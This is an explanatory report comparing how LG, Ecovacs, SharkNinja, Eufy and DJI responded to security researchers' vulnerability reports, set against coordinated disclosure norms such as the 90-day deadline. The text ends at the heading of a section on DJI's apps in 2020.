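# How consumer robot and smart device makers have handled security disclosures

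## What should happen when someone finds a flaw in a connected device?

Consumer robots and smart home devices are internet-connected machines that people buy for the house, the garden or play, such as robot vacuum cleaners, camera drones, robot dogs, humanoids and talking toys. Security researchers, at security firms or working alone, have reported serious weaknesses in these products for more than ten years. Some makers fixed the product within weeks and thanked the researcher, while others never replied or replied through lawyers. Security professionals roughly agree on what a good response looks like, though they still argue about deadlines.

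A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in a product that lets someone do what its owner did not permit. Most are ordinary mistakes, such as a programmer forgetting to make the server check who is sending a request, or a factory shipping every unit with the same password. On a website, such a mistake usually exposes people's data, but in a home robot it can let a stranger watch and listen inside the home. Many of these machines carry a camera and a microphone and move around near beds and desks. An intruder may also be able to drive the robot, and a humanoid or a drone is heavy or sharp enough to hurt someone.

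An owner's phone often controls the robot through the maker's server rather than directly. The server keeps a connection open to every unit in use, so one mistake on it can expose all of those units at once, in every country where the maker sells.

### The stages, and who does what

The usual approach is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline, often 90 days. The fullest recent official account is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the US National Security Agency and cyber-security bodies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK. The advice is not binding, and because it addresses software suppliers in general, a robot maker has to adapt some of it.

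A researcher who finds a flaw first looks for someone to tell. A well-prepared maker has a vulnerability disclosure policy on its website that explains how to report a flaw, when the company will respond and how it will treat the reporter. CISA also recommends a security.txt file, which lists contact details in a standard format. Some makers offer neither, so the researcher ends up writing to customer support. CISA advises companies to keep vulnerability reports separate from customer support, because support staff may overlook a report, underestimate its seriousness or accidentally make it public.

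The report should summarize the flaw, give evidence that it is real and estimate the harm. CISA wants researchers to go no further than they must to confirm the flaw. Its examples of conduct that a policy may forbid include copying or deleting data and sharing access with others.

The maker should then acknowledge the report, which CISA suggests doing within two to three business days. Its engineers try to reproduce the problem, decide how serious it is and keep the researcher informed while they work. Once they have a fix, CISA recommends that they let the researcher test it before release and search their other code for the same kind of mistake. That search is important for a company whose vacuums, mowers and cameras share an app or a server.

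The flaw also needs a CVE, a public identifier for one known vulnerability, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. Many larger suppliers can issue CVEs for their own products, and CISA, which sponsors the CVE programme, has put the number of issuing bodies at 453. A maker that can't issue its own can request one from another issuing body.

Once the fix is ready, the maker publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw, the affected products and the remedy. CISA recommends that the advisory also state the root cause and whether anyone has exploited the flaw, credit the researcher, and be readable without a login. It tells makers to avoid silent fixes, which the release notes don't mention, because users are far less likely to install them. It also opposes blanket non-disclosure agreements. The researcher normally publishes their own write-up on a date agreed with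 the maker.

When this breaks down, a coordinator can step in. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. It offers help when a maker is unreachable, when a flaw may affect several makers, or when maker and researcher disagree about whether the flaw exists or how bad it is. It may turn a case down for low severity or lack of staff, according to *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. If it accepts, it contacts the maker and plans to publish 45 days after that first attempt, even if the maker doesn't reply. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC will also assign the CVE if the maker cannot or will not.

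CISA runs a similar service that covers connected consumer devices as well as industrial and medical equipment. Idaho National Laboratory supplies some of the staff. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how an analyst there first checks that the finding is new, then opens a case and puts the researcher and the maker in touch. Neither service repairs flaws, but a company may find a coordinator harder to ignore than the researcher, and the coordinator adds a publication date that the company does not control.

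### Where the 90 days come from

Deadlines exist because makers who could choose their own date often chose a very late one. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October it would generally publish flaws 45 days after they were reported, whether or not a patch existed. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) complained that software vendors were using "responsible" disclosure to delay repairs, sometimes for years, and proposed an upper limit of 60 days for critical flaws in widely used software.

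The 90-day deadline came from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products. In February 2015, Google (2015) extended the deadline to the rest of the company. At the time, CERT/CC allowed 45 days, Yahoo allowed 90, and ZDI, a programme that buys reports of flaws, allowed 120. Google described its choice as "middle-of-the-road", and there is little other reasoning behind the number. Google did have some evidence that makers could meet the deadline, since 85% of the 154 Project Zero flaws that vendors had fixed by then had taken 90 days or less.

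The case for deadlines rests largely on the same team's records. On its question-and-answer page, Project Zero (2019) writes that Google's researchers had previously let vendors set the date for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. By July 2025, when the page was last updated, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws within the deadline. This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Project Zero also tends to pick prominent targets, such as Adobe's Flash, whose makers have security staff and know what Google will do when time runs out. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a toy company would respond to its first notice with a deadline.

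The objection to deadlines is that publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. Project Zero replies that it usually reveals only one of the several parts an attack needs, and that anyone able to supply the others could probably have managed without its help. That is plausible for a phone or a web browser, but less so for a cheap device, where a single flaw may be enough for an attack. Project Zero also concedes that attackers prefer published flaws that take little extra work to exploit.

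The usual 90-day deadline is getting shorter. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Project Zero would cut its deadline to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Three days later, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would allow 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for others, on reports it makes from January 2027. The main reason both give is that AI models find flaws so readily that someone else, perhaps an attacker, may soon find the same one, so flaws no longer stay secret for months. Silvanovich adds that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. CERT/CC's policy page, however, says that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that cutting the time further would not realistically help.

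Ninety days is still the fair standard for judging how makers handled reports they received over the past ten years, because most of them could have expected it, though it will seem generous by 2028.

### Cloud fixes and firmware fixes

Whether a robot maker can meet any of these dates depends heavily on where the flaw is. If it is on the maker's server, engineers can fix it there, which is called a cloud fix. This protects every device at once without any action from owners, and a competent team can sometimes finish it in days.

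A firmware fix repairs the software on the device itself, so it has to reach every affected device. Engineers must build it for each affected model and test it on real machines, because a bad update can disable a robot or make it move in unintended ways. If the flaw is in a component from a chip supplier, the robot maker must first wait for that supplier's fix. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes this delay between a supplier's patch and the finished product, and notes that users aren't protected until the update is on their device. A vacuum left in a cupboard with a flat battery is still vulnerable a year after the maker announces a fix. Silvanovich calls the interval between a fix's release and its installation the "patch gap".

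Flaws are hardest to fix in old models. To repair a vacuum from several years ago, a company needs the old build tools, some surviving test units and engineers who could otherwise work on a product that still earns money. If the company has ended support or gone out of business, no update comes, and the vacuum keeps running with the flaw. Householder, Wassermann and colleagues at CERT/CC (2017) discuss connected devices under the heading "Long-Lived and Hard-to-Patch" in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

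If a robot's commands pass through the maker's server, engineers can sometimes block the dangerous ones there, which protects even robots that will never get new firmware. They can also switch off a feature. Neither measure helps much if an attacker can reach the robot directly, for instance over Bluetooth.

The organisations that are shortening their deadlines have made some allowance for slow repairs. Anthropic promises to agree a separate timetable for software that is hard to deploy, such as critical infrastructure. Silvanovich urges vendors to prepare responses other than patches. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still allows exceptions, but there have been only five in twelve years. Neither announcement mentions household robots, and a maker that counts on special treatment may not get it.

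### Five yardsticks

Five measures make it possible to set one maker's answer beside another's.

Time to first reply is the number of days from the first report to the first answer from a person at the maker. An automatic receipt does not count. The first report counts even if it went to the wrong mailbox, because the maker should make the right one easy to find. CISA's two to three business days is a reasonable target.

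Time to fix runs from the same day until a repair reaches users. It does not end when the maker promises a repair or receives a patch from a chip supplier.

The share of affected models fixed is included because time to fix alone can make a company's response look better than it is. A company that repairs its current flagship in three weeks but leaves four older models unpatched has a short time to fix, even though most of the affected models are still vulnerable.

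The honesty of a company's public statements can be judged by comparing what it told customers with what the researchers had demonstrated and with anything the company later admitted. A maker may fairly dispute how likely an attack is, but it should not deny a flaw that its engineers have already reproduced or announce a repair that does not work.

Treatment of the reporter covers progress updates, credit, any payment under a bug bounty (a programme that pays people who report flaws under its rules) and any attempt by the company to silence or threaten them. CISA recommends that every policy include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, though how much protection this gives depends on the law.

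Most of the dates behind these measures come from timelines that researchers publish. Researchers have reputations to build, and the maker's side of the correspondence seldom appears, so a long silence in a timeline may be due to a lost email.

### LG's Hom-Bot, 2017

One early case went roughly as intended. Researchers at the security company Check Point took apart LG's Hom-Bot, a robot vacuum with a camera on top, then examined SmartThinQ, the phone app and online service that control it and LG's other connected appliances. A flaw in the login process let an attacker take over another customer's account. According to Check Point (2017), the attacker could then watch live video from the vacuum's camera and control any other appliance on the account, including ovens and refrigerators. International Business Times reported that the app gave the owner no warning of the intrusion. LG had sold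 more than 400,000 Hom-Bots in the first half of 2016.

Check Point reported the flaw to LG on 31 July 2017. LG released a repaired version of the app on 29 September, 60 days later and well within the 90-day norm. Check Point published the details on 26 October, 87 days after its report and nearly four weeks after the fix, which gave owners some time to update. Under the 30-day rule that Project Zero plans for 2028, the details would have come out a month before the fix.

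Information on the other measures is less complete. Neither company published the date of LG's first reply, but LG said it was working with Check Point in August, so it replied within a month. The fix came mainly through the phone app, which is quicker to update than firmware but, unlike a cloud fix, still depends on each customer getting the update. International Business Times noted that some people might have to update by hand. Check Point advised owners to update the appliances as well, but its account gives no figure for how many did.

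LG treated Check Point's researchers well. It publicly praised the firm and said it planned to keep working with such companies. But LG said little about the flaw itself. In Check Point's press release, LG manager Koonseok Lee described a joint effort in August to detect security issues and said the system was now running "issue-free". He did not mention that strangers could have looked through the vacuum's camera. Customers learned that from Check Point's part of the release, which ran under a headline about the two companies joining forces. Check Point sells security services, which is a reason to be cautious about its praise for LG's conduct.

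## How have robot vacuum makers answered researchers?

LG fixed a flaw in its Hom-Bot robot vacuum in 60 days, before customers heard of it. Two other makers later handled reports worse. Ecovacs, a Chinese company and one of the largest makers of robot vacuums, did not answer researchers' reports, told owners not to worry and then changed its mind. SharkNinja, an American appliance maker, acknowledged a report within weeks but fixed the flaw only after the researcher published it.

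### Ecovacs and the unanswered reports

Ecovacs makes Deebot vacuums and Goat lawnmowers. *Ecovacs Deebot*, an undated review by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, found that the company had no programme for reporting bugs and that the vacuum did not meet Mozilla's minimum security standards. Researchers who found a flaw therefore had no obvious place to report it. The review listed no known incident at the company in the previous three years, so it was evidently written before 2024.

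Security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke found a series of weaknesses in Ecovacs machines and reported them to the company, which did not answer. In May 2024, strangers took over several Ecovacs vacuums in American homes. Researchers had warned the company before then, according to PC Gamer.

Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024) describes what happened to Daniel Swenson, a Minnesota lawyer, after his Ecovacs Deebot X2 began making a noise like a broken-up radio signal, with snippets of what might have been a voice. In the Ecovacs app, he saw that someone outside his household was using the live camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the vacuum, which then began shouting racist obscenities. He switched it off and put it in the garage. It had been near a bathroom that his youngest children used.

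On the day Swenson moved his vacuum to the garage, another Deebot X2 chased a dog around a house in Los Angeles while intruders shouted through its speaker. Five days later, a third Ecovacs vacuum shouted racial slurs at its owners in El Paso, Texas, until they unplugged it. This sequence comes from Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*, which draws on reporting by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC). Nobody knows how many other vacuums intruders entered. According to Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot vacuums get hacked*, Swenson was grateful that his intruders had made themselves obvious, because they could have watched his family in silence. The known cases therefore overrepresent intruders who wanted to be noticed.

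ABC did not report these cases until October. In August 2024, Giese and Luedtke presented their findings at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas. Paganini reported in *Hackers can take over Ecovacs home robots to spy on their owners* (2024) that they had examined 11 Ecovacs devices and described how attackers could use the company's vacuums and lawnmowers to spy on owners. Ecovacs then responded, but publicly and to play the matter down, saying that users did not need to "worry excessively".

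A company may fairly argue that an attack is unlikely, and some of these attacks required the intruder to be within Bluetooth range. But Ecovacs reassured owners about three months after strangers had shouted at some of its customers through their own vacuums. About two weeks after the talk, it reversed its position and promised repairs. The first warning had reached Ecovacs before May, so researchers had waited more than three months for any answer.

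On 3 October ABC journalists demonstrated the weaknesses by taking control of a nearby Ecovacs vacuum over Bluetooth and watching live through its camera. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that keeps a database of harm involving AI, listed the story as *Robot Vacuum Security Breach Exposes Privacy Risks* (2024) and classed it as an incident that had caused actual harm. ABC's reports on the American homes followed within days, and outlets around the world repeated them.

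### How far Ecovacs's explanation goes

Ecovacs attributed the hijackings to credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other services. Many people reuse passwords, so this may well be how the intruders got into the accounts, but it leaves two things unexplained.

The problems with Swenson's vacuum continued after he changed his password. A new password should shut out anyone who relies on the old one, unless the service leaves existing sessions open. The app also required a separate PIN before it showed live video, so a stolen password alone should not have been enough to access the camera.

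A US government notice published the following January helps explain how attackers could have reached the camera. CISA's *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025) lists client-side authentication as one of the flaws, meaning that the user's app performs a check that the company's server should perform. An attacker who avoids the normal app can skip that check, and one who had logged in to an Ecovacs account could get past the PIN. Leaked passwords and a flaw in Ecovacs's own service could therefore both have played a part, but the company's explanation covered only its customers' part.

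Ecovacs closed this gap with version 3.0.2 of its phone app and a change to its cloud service dated 17 December 2024. That was about four months after the DEF CON talk and more than six months after the hijackings. Although much of the fix was made in the cloud, it took more than 90 days from the day the company could no longer say it was unaware of the problem.

### What Ecovacs repaired and what it left

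The January notice covers nine flaws. An attacker nearby or on the right network could combine some of them to take complete control of a robot. Ecovacs had repaired four of the nine.

Besides the PIN flaw, Ecovacs had fixed one flaw in its phone app and two in its robots' firmware. One firmware flaw let an attacker insert their own commands, and CISA lists repaired versions for 12 models, four of them Goat lawnmowers. Because of the other, the robots did not properly check that they were connected to Ecovacs's servers, and CISA lists repaired versions for 20 models. CISA warned that its list of affected products was incomplete.

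It lists no fix for the other five flaws and describes the affected products only as all versions of "unspecified robots". These flaws include installing software without checking that it is genuine, built-in passwords and encryption keys, and sensitive information stored in readable form. One concerns the password for the root account, which has full control of the machine. GCVE's *CVE-2024-11147*, a record in a public vulnerability database, lists the Deebot 900's firmware as vulnerable. That older model is on neither list of repaired robots.

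Some of these weaknesses are useful mainly to an attacker who already has some access to the robot, but an owner reading the notice in January 2025 could do nothing about them.

The next disclosure went better. Giese, Luedtke and a third researcher, Chris Anderson, reported three more flaws in the link between Ecovacs vacuums and their base stations, where the machines charge and empty themselves. Anyone who knew a vacuum's serial number could easily work out the keys that protected the link. The base station also accepted firmware updates without checking them, so an attacker could send a malicious one.

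CISA published its notice on 15 May 2025 and updated it 56 days later, on 10 July, when Ecovacs had fixes for every listed model. The updated notice, *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, lists four X1 models and the whole T10, T20 and T30 series, and credits all three researchers. CISA knew of no attacks that used these flaws. The notice does not give the date the researchers first wrote to Ecovacs, so the full time to fix is unknown, though longer than 56 days.

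Owners had to keep updating their firmware to stay protected. The repaired version for the X1 Omni and X1 Turbo was 2.4.41 in the January notice and 2.4.45 in the summer one. Owners who installed only the first update were exposed to the newer flaws. Ecovacs said it had pushed the update to all users, but according to the notice they still had to install it to complete the repair.

CISA's general advice in the same notice is of little use to a household. The agency issued the warning in a format designed for industrial equipment, so the advice is to place control systems behind firewalls and separate them from business networks. The one instruction a vacuum owner needs, to install the update, takes up a few lines.

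On 10 August 2026 a new record appeared for weak root passwords on two machines in Ecovacs's Deebot Pro line, the M1 and the K1VAC. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-66408* (2026), from Croatia's national computer emergency team, gives the flaw a moderate score of 4.6 out of 10, since an attacker needs physical access to the machine. The danger is small, but the January 2025 notice had already covered a root password problem in the company's robots, so either Ecovacs did not search the Pro line for the same mistake or the search missed these two models.

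### SharkNinja's 141 days

In 2026 a researcher who publishes as tokay0 took apart a Shark robot vacuum he had bought. The vacuum communicates through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing service. Each vacuum holds a digital certificate that identifies it to AWS, which should let it exchange messages only about itself. Shark's rules were too broad, so anyone with the certificate from one vacuum could send commands to other Shark devices in the same AWS region, one of the geographical areas into which Amazon divides its service.

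Edwin Shuttleworth, who leads security testing at the firm Finite State, called this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" in Rogerson's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (2026). The cloud service correctly identified each vacuum but did not restrict what it could do. Shuttleworth added that several modest weaknesses had combined into a serious one. Weak protection inside the vacuum let someone extract the certificate, the cloud accepted it too widely, and the vacuums ran dangerous commands from the cloud. A company that tests its firmware and servers separately could miss how serious the combination is.

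Getting the certificate took hands-on access to a vacuum. That was a weak barrier, because an attacker could simply buy one.

SharkNinja had some warning that such mistakes happen. On 25 February 2026, Fortune (2026) described how the drone maker DJI's servers had treated one man as the owner of nearly 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries. On 1 March, tokay0 reported his own finding to SharkNinja.

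SharkNinja already had a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which promises to acknowledge every report within three business days and to give regular updates on connected products until the company has resolved the problem. According to CyberInsider, SharkNinja acknowledged the report in March, so its first reply took at most 30 days. It is unclear whether that reply came from a person who had read the report or was only a receipt.

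The usual 90 days ran out on 30 May. The researcher then asked MITRE, which runs the CVE system, for an identifier. He published on 13 July, 134 days after his report, while the flaw was still unfixed, but withheld the code that would have made an attack easy to copy. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) gives the notice as more than six months, but he made his report in March, about four and a half months before publication.

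SharkNinja's policy does not allow researchers to publish as tokay0 did. Anyone who reports under it agrees to keep every detail confidential "until SharkNinja has confirmed that the vulnerability has been remediated" or has given written permission. The clause sets no deadline, so a researcher could be bound indefinitely if the company never finishes the repair. CISA opposes blanket non-disclosure agreements. If tokay0 had followed the policy, owners would have had no way of knowing in July that they might want to take their vacuums offline.

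SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July, a week after publication and 141 days after the report. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the company made the change in its cloud, so owners had nothing to install. The researcher had said all along that changing SharkNinja's AWS settings would be enough, though the company would first have had to check that stricter rules did not cut off vacuums that depended on the existing loose ones.

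The researcher found that another Shark vacuum, with older firmware, had tighter permissions. CyberInsider reports that he suspects SharkNinja introduced the mistake later, when it changed how it set up new devices. If he is right, the company had once set permissions properly and already had a working model for its fix.

### What the researcher tested and what he only counted

Headlines spoke of millions of vulnerable vacuums. The evidence for that is thinner than the evidence for the flaw itself.

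The researcher tried the attack only on vacuums he owned, as James also reports in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (2026). Using the certificate from one, he ran commands on a second Shark model and then steered it remotely. The machines he tested stored the Wi-Fi password in readable form, along with maps of the home, and models with a camera gave access to live video. His results on these vacuums are solid, and SharkNinja did not dispute them.

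To estimate how many other machines were at risk, he watched the traffic in one AWS region for 24 hours. He saw more than 10.5 million messages and 1,517,605 different Shark serial numbers. About 44% of those devices (673,816) sent a type of message associated with the command feature he had abused, which he took as a sign that they supported the feature.

Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) reports that the researcher observed 674,000 vacuums communicating with the cloud but did not test them individually. Their messages suggest that they could have received an unauthorized command, though some might have rejected it.

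The count also does not show how many certificates an attacker could have misused, because a vacuum can be open to commands from others while its own certificate is properly restricted. The researcher wrote that it was hard to estimate how many devices were affected and "even more difficult" to find which ones held the faulty certificates. An attacker would have needed only one faulty certificate per region, so the number of possible victims matters more to owners than the number of faulty certificates.

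Nobody can scale the figure up to the whole world either. Amazon has 39 regions, which it keeps isolated from one another, and it is not known how many SharkNinja uses or how many vacuums are in each. The research also does not show which countries' machines were in the region the researcher watched. He thought the true number was higher than 673,816, which is likely because the count covers only one region and leaves out devices that were switched off that day, but "millions" remains a guess.

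The count is also a poor measure of how many people could have been watched at home, since not every Shark vacuum has a camera. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

### SharkNinja's account of it

In a statement that James dates to 21 July, SharkNinja said it knew of the report on "some of our robot vacuums" and had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability". It added that it took privacy and data security "incredibly seriously". Vacuum Wars added the same assurance to its article on 24 July, after SharkNinja got in touch.

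The statement seems accurate, because the researcher himself records the flaw as patched on 20 July, but it omits what a stranger could have done in owners' homes. SharkNinja did not say how many vacuums were affected, why the repair took 141 days, or whether it had checked its records for signs of earlier misuse. An outside researcher can see that the commands no longer work, but only SharkNinja can settle whether anyone misused them earlier, because it and Amazon hold whatever logs exist from the months before the patch.

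SharkNinja's phrase "the identified vulnerability" also leaves it unclear whether the rest of the chain has been fixed. A change in the cloud stops one vacuum from commanding another, but it cannot change how a vacuum stores a Wi-Fi password or strengthen the protection that tokay0 bypassed when he took his apart. SharkNinja mentions neither problem in its statement. Someone who obtains a discarded vacuum may still be able to read the previous owner's Wi-Fi password from it.

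Some of the advice owners received in July was also wrong. CyberInsider suggested installing the latest firmware, which would not have fixed a fault in the company's cloud. Malwarebytes correctly told owners that they could not patch the fault themselves, and suggested disconnecting the vacuum from Wi-Fi or switching off remote control. SharkNinja could have given the same advice in a short public notice in the spring, though that would also have alerted attackers that a flaw existed.

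### Eufy's wrong version numbers

The case of Eufy, a brand of the Chinese electronics company Anker, shows that a repair can go wrong after the maker has finished it. In September 2026, CISA published a notice about flaws in two Eufy vacuums, the Omni C20 and the X10 Pro Omni, that let an outsider run commands or programs on them. Vacuum Wars relayed Eufy's advice to update to version 1.6.4 or later.

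On 27 October CISA corrected the fixed version number it had listed for two Eufy robot vacuums, changing it to 1.4.6 or later for the C20 and 3.1.36 for the X10 Pro, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (2026).

For the C20, the error was mostly a nuisance, since owners with version 1.4.6 already had the fix but would have looked for another update. It was worse for the X10 Pro, because any version between 1.6.4 and 3.1.36 would have looked safe according to the September notice but lacked the fix. Owners had the wrong version numbers for at least 27 days, and those who checked only once, in September, may still have them.

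It is not clear whether Eufy gave CISA the wrong version number or CISA made the mistake. Either way, a company should notice within a day or two when a government warning lists the wrong version of its firmware. The dates of the first report and Eufy's first reply are not public, so how quickly Eufy replied cannot be compared with the other companies' response times.

### Where the makers differ

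The table sets the four makers side by side, with LG's figures from 2017.

| Maker | First reply | Time to fix | Left open | The company's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG, 2017 | Within a month | 60 days, mainly through the app | Phones whose owners did not update | System now "issue-free" |
| Ecovacs, 2024–25 | None before the August 2024 talk | About four months from the talk for the PIN flaw | Five of nine flaws in January 2025 | No need to "worry excessively", then a promise to repair |
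| SharkNinja, 2026 | Within 30 days | 141 days, in the cloud | Possibly the readable Wi-Fi passwords | "Completely addressed" |
| Eufy, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | X10 Pro owners who relied on the September number | Update to 1.6.4, later corrected |

Having a way to report flaws helps researchers get a reply, but not much beyond that. Ecovacs had no programme and did not reply. SharkNinja had a policy that promised a reply within three days, and it did reply, but the repair still came 51 days after the usual deadline. The policy also promised updates but set no date for a repair, and the researcher's promise to stay silent removed the pressure that a date would have created.

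Publication seems to have done more. Ecovacs relented about two weeks after the DEF CON talk, and SharkNinja made its change within a week of tokay0's post. The timing does not prove that publicity caused the repairs, because SharkNinja's engineers might have been about to finish anyway. But the researcher had already waited 134 days, so a coincidence seems unlikely. The sample is also skewed, because journalists write about hacked vacuums that shout at people and companies that ignore warnings, but rarely about a maker that quietly repairs a flaw in three weeks.

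SharkNinja's delay also looks worse because it had the smaller job. It had to change permissions on a service it controlled, while Ecovacs had to prepare and test firmware for dozens of models, including lawnmowers with blades, and then get owners to install it. Ecovacs was slower to listen, but by the summer of 2025 it was working with the researchers it had once ignored and had repairs for every model on CISA's second list.

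LG, Ecovacs and SharkNinja all told customers that they were safe, or soon would be, but none of the companies explained in those statements that a stranger could have looked through the vacuum's camera. Owners learned this from Check Point, Giese and Luedtke, and tokay0.

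## How have drone makers, above all DJI, answered researchers?

DJI, a company in Shenzhen, China, sells most of the world's consumer drones and has a longer public history with security researchers than any of the vacuum makers. Since 2017, researchers have reported flaws in its servers, phone apps, drones and, most recently, its first robot vacuum, which is a long enough record to see whether its conduct improved. DJI sent a legal letter in 2017 to a researcher who had asked about the rules first, but in 2026 it paid one who had ignored them. It has been slower to stop understating problems to customers or overstating how thoroughly it has fixed them.

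### A bounty without rules

DJI launched its bug bounty at the end of August 2017, offering between $100 and $30,000 for each flaw. The US Army had banned its drones earlier that month over unspecified "cyber vulnerabilities", as Meyer reported in *Drone-Maker DJI Wants You to Find Its Weak Spots* (2017). DJI said that people who found flaws had tended to post them on social media, and that it now wanted to work with those people.

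According to IBTimes UK, Andreas Makris, a hacker who had studied DJI's products, said that he and others had already shown the company many security flaws and found it uninterested in most of them.

The one-page launch announcement did not make clear which systems researchers could test or what they could publish afterwards. DJI published its rules on 16 November, 80 days after the launch. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for others, said in CyberScoop's *How DJI fumbled its bug bounty program and created a PR nightmare* that DJI had not planned ahead or asked experts for help. DJI's spokesman Adam Lisberg replied that there was "no standard model" for such programmes.

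### Kevin Finisterre's report

Kevin Finisterre, who later examined robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, had suggested that DJI offer a bug bounty. Four days after DJI launched its program, he contacted the company about a serious leak, according to Synek, in *Security researcher gives up $30,000 bug bounty*. DJI's developers had put source code containing secret keys on the code-sharing website GitHub. One key belonged to the certificate that browsers use to verify DJI's website, and others protected the drones' firmware.

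Finisterre asked whether the bounty covered DJI's servers and heard nothing for two weeks. On 26 September he found more keys in public code, and they opened some of DJI's storage on Amazon's cloud. He wrote again the next day. DJI replied within hours, according to extracts from his account in sUAS News' *Don’t mess with bug bounty hunters, DJI full infrastructure compromise* (2017). The company apologised for the delay and said that the programme covered "all the security issues in firmware, application and servers".

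Finisterre then sent a 31-page report. The storage held customers' flight logs and images of their passports and driving licences, according to SecurityWeek's *Drone Maker DJI, Researcher Quarrel Over Bug Bounty Program*. He searched it for military and government addresses to judge how serious the exposure was, and immediately found flight logs for potentially sensitive places. DJI had encrypted some of the newer data, but with a single fixed password.

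On 28 September DJI told him that he had earned the top reward of $30,000. After nearly a month of silence, DJI sent him a contract, according to Techdirt's *Drone-Maker DJI Offers Bug Bounty Program, Then Threatens Bug-Finder With The CFAA*. It essentially barred him from discussing his findings in public or even revealing that he had done security work for DJI, as The Verge Today (2017) reported. The contract also gave him no protection from legal action.

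While Finisterre was negotiating with a DJI representative in the United States, DJI's lawyers in China sent him a letter citing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. DJI claimed in the letter that he had entered a system outside the bounty. Its bounty staff had told him in writing that servers were included, although Brendan Schulman, a DJI executive, wrote after DJI received his report that they were not. Lawyers he consulted called the contract "extremely risky", and paying one of them to renegotiate it would have taken thousands of dollars from the reward. He gave up the money and published his story on 16 November.

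### DJI's side

On the same day, DJI (2017) issued a statement calling Finisterre a "hacker" who had refused standard terms and "threatened DJI if his terms were not met". Six days later, DJI gave a milder account in The Next Web's *Researcher informs drone maker DJI about bugs, gets called a ‘hacker’* (2017), saying it had warned him with a draft letter from its legal department and he had walked away from the talks.

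DJI (2017) gave its fullest reply on 25 November, when it denied threatening a participant. It described the letter as an unsigned draft expressing concern about possible breaches of the law, and pointed out that Finisterre had kept negotiating for two weeks afterwards without complaint. The missing signature matters less than DJI suggests, because most people who receive a letter from a company's lawyers citing an anti-hacking law will take it as a threat.

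Other parts of DJI's reply are stronger. The company said it had replaced the compromised certificate at once and secured the storage within a day of the report, which is faster than any repair by the vacuum makers. It also said that its last draft limited confidentiality to 90 days, after which Finisterre could publish, and that he had agreed to this in principle. Ninety days is the usual period, and far better than the open-ended clause in SharkNinja's policy. Finisterre told CyberScoop that the final conditions were still far-reaching and excessive. Both accounts may be true, because the 90-day limit covered only confidentiality, and Techdirt reports that the final offer still did not protect him from legal action.

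Finisterre's conduct divided security researchers. Some thought he should not have looked through the data and that DJI's terms were reasonable. Under CISA's current advice, he should have stopped once he confirmed that the keys worked, though DJI might then not have learned that sensitive flight logs were exposed. He also worked for Department 13, which makes equipment for tracking and jamming drones, but said he had done the research independently.

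DJI's investigators provisionally concluded that only one party had downloaded data from the storage. That may be right for the storage Finisterre reported. But according to him, members of an online chat group had spent weeks discussing other DJI storage folders that anyone could open, which held photographs and receipts customers had sent to DJI's support staff.

DJI also said that it had dismissed the developers responsible for the leak, calling their behaviour "inexcusable", and offered this as proof that it took the matter seriously. The dismissals may backfire over time, since an engineer who notices a similar mistake of their own now has a reason to hide it.

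In the same months, another researcher, Sean Melia, complained to The Register, a technology news site, that DJI had undervalued a flaw he had reported. DJI answered that he had broken a non-disclosure agreement by talking to a reporter and had not been open about his findings, which Melia denied. HackerOne, a platform that manages bug bounties, told CyberScoop that Melia had reported 813 valid flaws to 69 organisations and that it knew of no complaints from any of them.

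Lisberg said that 12 researchers had accepted DJI's terms, and that the company wanted to "retain the ability to not disclose". The rules DJI published in November gave it "sole discretion" over when, how and in how much detail to make a reported flaw public. The researchers who were content with DJI were therefore the least free to talk about their dealings with it. The public record of the programme's first months is almost entirely about two quarrels, which may make the programme look worse than it was.

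### Check Point's report, 2018

In March 2018, Check Point, the firm that had reported the flaw in LG's Hom-Bot, contacted DJI about a weakness in how its online forum identified users. The weakness could have let an attacker into customers' accounts. According to *Chinese Drone Giant DJI Fixed This Major Security Vulnerability* (Vanian, 2018), the attacker might have stolen personal data and taken control of fleets of drones.

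DJI finished the repair by September, about six months after the report and twice the usual 90 days. The repair covered several websites and apps, which made it a larger job than closing one storage folder. Check Point had reported the flaws under the bounty and did not publish until 8 November, when the two companies announced them jointly in Check Point's *Security Flaws Created Potential For Hackers to Access DJI Drone Users’ Accounts* (2018). DJI clearly had a better relationship with Check Point than with Finisterre.

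### The 2020 dispute over DJI's apps

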